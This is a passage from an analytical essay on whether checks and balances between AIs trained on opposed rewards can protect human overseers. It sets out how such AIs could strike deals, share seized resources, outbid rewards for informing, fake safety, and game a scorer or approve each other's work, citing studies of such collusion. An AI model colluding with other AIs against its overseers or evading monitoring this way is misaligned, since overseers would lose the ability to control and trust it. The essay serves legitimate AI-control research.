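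Enemies can cooperate without exotic abilities. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the example of two colonial powers that hate each other but still divide up a weaker people's land. A clever member of the local tribe may try to play them off against each other, but the powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, so they can always make each other a better offer than the tribe can.

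A reader replied in a comment on that post that AIs which partly share human interests would form their own coalition, as the Allies did in the Second World War. This may be right, but it depends on developers having already given some of the AIs partly good goals. Checks and balances were attractive because no single AI would need such goals.

### When a deal exists

Suppose an AI rewarded for expansion attempts something its overseers would forbid, and an AI rewarded for restraint can expose the attempt. The table shows three possible outcomes, where x and y are positive numbers.

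| Outcome | Expanding AI | Restraining AI | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restraining AI exposes the attempt | −x | +x | Protected |
| The attempt succeeds despite the restraining AI | +x | −x | Harmed |
| The two AIs cooperate | +y | +y | Harmed |

If every attempt must either be exposed or succeed, the game is zero-sum, and no deal can leave both AIs better off than competing would.

Both AIs may do better by cooperating than by competing. Let x be 10, so that the winner of a contest gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and suppose the restraining AI wins 70 per cent of contests. It expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 from a contest, and the expanding AI expects −4. If cooperating gives each of them 5, both prefer it. If it gives each of them only 2, the restraining AI would refuse an even split, but both would still do better than in the contest if the restraining AI got 5 and the expanding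 AI got −1. If the AIs can divide the total freely, any cooperative outcome with a total above zero can be split so that both prefer it to the contest.

When more than two players compete, two of them can still gain at the expense of the rest, just as two AIs can gain at the expense of their overseers. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a secret alliance in a purely competitive four-player game. Ten of the twelve models accepted almost every time, although the offer described the advantage as unfair to the others. The experiment shows that models will accept such an offer, but not that models trained against each other would come up with one.

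Even a strictly zero-sum contest between the AIs protects the overseers only if the restraining AI wins by doing what the overseers want. An AI trained to minimise the number of paperclips would be directly opposed to one trained to maximise it, but might give no more weight to people's interests.

### Whether the AIs would keep the deal

A deal that benefits both AIs can still fail if each does better by breaking it. The overseers can encourage an AI to break the deal by rewarding it for reporting the other.

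Suppose the overseers have resources worth 100, and two AIs plan to seize them and share them equally. If the AIs are weak and the plan has a 1 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.5 to each of them, and a reward of 1 for reporting it is enough to break the alliance. If they are strong and the chance is 90 per cent, the plan is worth 45 to each, so the overseers would have to promise an informer almost half of everything they have. Penalties for failed attempts would help, but they would matter less as failure became less likely.

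Yudkowsky adds that highly capable AIs could trust each other's promises by reasoning about each other's code. People couldn't do this, so they would be left out of these agreements. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees about the early stages. He argues that the first very capable AIs will probably be messy systems and will have to judge each other by their behaviour, much as people do.

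Overseers could also make cooperation with people more attractive to AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disable the other even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs certain legal rights to reduce the risk of conflict. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's rights and ignore ours. Other AIs might not distrust an AI for taking from humans, just as people don't distrust a farmer for taking eggs from a hen.

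### Whether more AIs would help

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most confident case against the objection that AIs would collude in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler argues that collusion is easy when AIs are few and similar, communicate freely and meet repeatedly, but hard when there are many different AIs with limited communication and a single defector can spoil the plan. Drexler also wants people to make the important choices, while AIs compete to propose and criticise plans.

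By these standards, a single pair of AIs is a poor design. A pair is the smallest group that can collude, and two AIs that share one set of weights, like Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender, are as similar to each other as possible.

If one auditor has a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, 20 auditors who decide independently have only a 12 per cent chance of all joining (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But if all 20 reason the same way, the chance is still 90 per cent. Yudkowsky expects capable AIs to behave more like the auditors who reason the same way, and writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent. Drexler proposes making the AIs different enough that they decide independently.

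Extra auditors also raise more false alarms. If each of 20 independent auditors wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless plans, about 64 per cent of harmless plans will draw at least one objection. The overseers must then decide which objections to believe, which is the refereeing problem that Karnofsky describes. If they block every plan that draws an objection, restraint will dominate and most harmless plans will be stopped.

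### What opposed training would actually produce

Training rewards are rarely exact opposites, and in several of the language-model designs they were deliberately not zero-sum. A grader that makes mistakes can also reward both AIs for an outcome that harms the overseers.

Even exactly opposite rewards wouldn't guarantee opposite goals. Yudkowsky points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans ended up caring about many other things. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else, agrees that training an AI on a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants that reward. An AI auditor rewarded for exposing faults might come to value winning arguments, solving puzzles or staying in operation. If the AI it audits also values staying in operation, the two share an interest that neither was rewarded for.

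This gap doesn't always favour collusion. Karnofsky thinks much depends on whether AIs develop "indexical" goals, or goals about themselves in particular. An AI that wants resources under its own control has a reason to distrust other AIs. Two AIs that both want the total reward given to all AIs to be high already share a goal, so they don't need to negotiate.

Christiano doubts that the debate should focus on the AIs' incentives. He argues that developers can keep training until they have an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals, whatever its motives. To show that the plan fails, Yudkowsky would have to establish both that AIs will want to cooperate with each other and that the behaviour developers can select for won't work as a check.

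*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. Two agents reviewing each other's work learned to approve it without the required evidence because the feedback rewarded this, and retraining cut the share of episodes in which both did so from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. But the researchers could tell exactly when an approval broke the rules, and the agents shared a reward in the game, so they were never opponents.

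The selection argument also has a weakness, which Christiano acknowledges in the same essay. Above some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. Training would then select for AIs that compete well while developers are in control, but it couldn't distinguish those that would keep competing from those that would make a deal when they had a real chance to take over.

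### When one side is much stronger

Opposition can also fail without any deal between the AIs. If the expanding AI wins 99 per cent of contests, the overseers lose even if the game is perfectly zero-sum and the restraining AI tries its hardest. Training can't easily correct the imbalance, because a learner that always loses gets no signal to improve. If the restraining AI is the stronger one, it can block useful work as well as dangerous work, and the overseers have nothing to restrain it with.

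Yudkowsky and Soares think a single AI might use an early lead to dominate all its competitors, although they call this hard to predict. Karnofsky agrees that the outlook would be very bad if AIs became far more capable than their supervisors, but sees no obvious reason developers would have to let this happen. They could train each AI to be only slightly more capable than the AIs and people supervising it, and then use it to help supervise the next. This requires patience, which companies and countries have little of when they are racing.

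It also means that the balance has to hold through many generations of AIs. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of upsetting it, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations would be about 40 per cent. Karnofsky therefore hopes that AIs will eventually help to build successors that are safe without a rival to restrain them.

The remedies for collusion and for unequal ability partly conflict. Karnofsky suggests giving auditors different abilities to make coordination harder, but a weaker auditor is easier to fool. A close copy of the AI rewarded for expansion could keep up with it, but Drexler says similarity is one of the conditions that make collusion easier.

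### What evidence would move each side

Current AIs do collude. Luo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test worked together to make the test's scorer pass unsolvable tasks. These agents were not rivals, however. Karnofsky and Drexler would have more reason to worry if AIs trained on opposed rewards began to sacrifice reward to protect each other without being prompted. The case against Drexler would be especially strong if AIs with different designs and training did this as readily as copies of the same model.

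Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to change their minds if today's AIs fail to collude, because their argument is about much more capable AIs. Researchers would learn more by offering increasingly capable AIs a joint outcome that is actually better for both, and checking whether those trained to compete keep refusing it. Even then, Yudkowsky would object that a sufficiently aware AI can choose to look safe. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments before the stakes are that high.

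Evidence about an AI's goals would be harder to dismiss. Karnofsky hopes researchers will learn to identify those goals from the AI's internal workings, which could show whether opposed rewards produce opposed goals. Yudkowsky replies that discovering a plot in one AI doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger AI that won't plot.

The effect of unequal ability is easier to measure, because researchers can test how often a weaker AI catches a stronger one and how quickly that rate falls as the gap widens. A steep fall would weaken the case for relying on checks and balances, even if the AIs never colluded.
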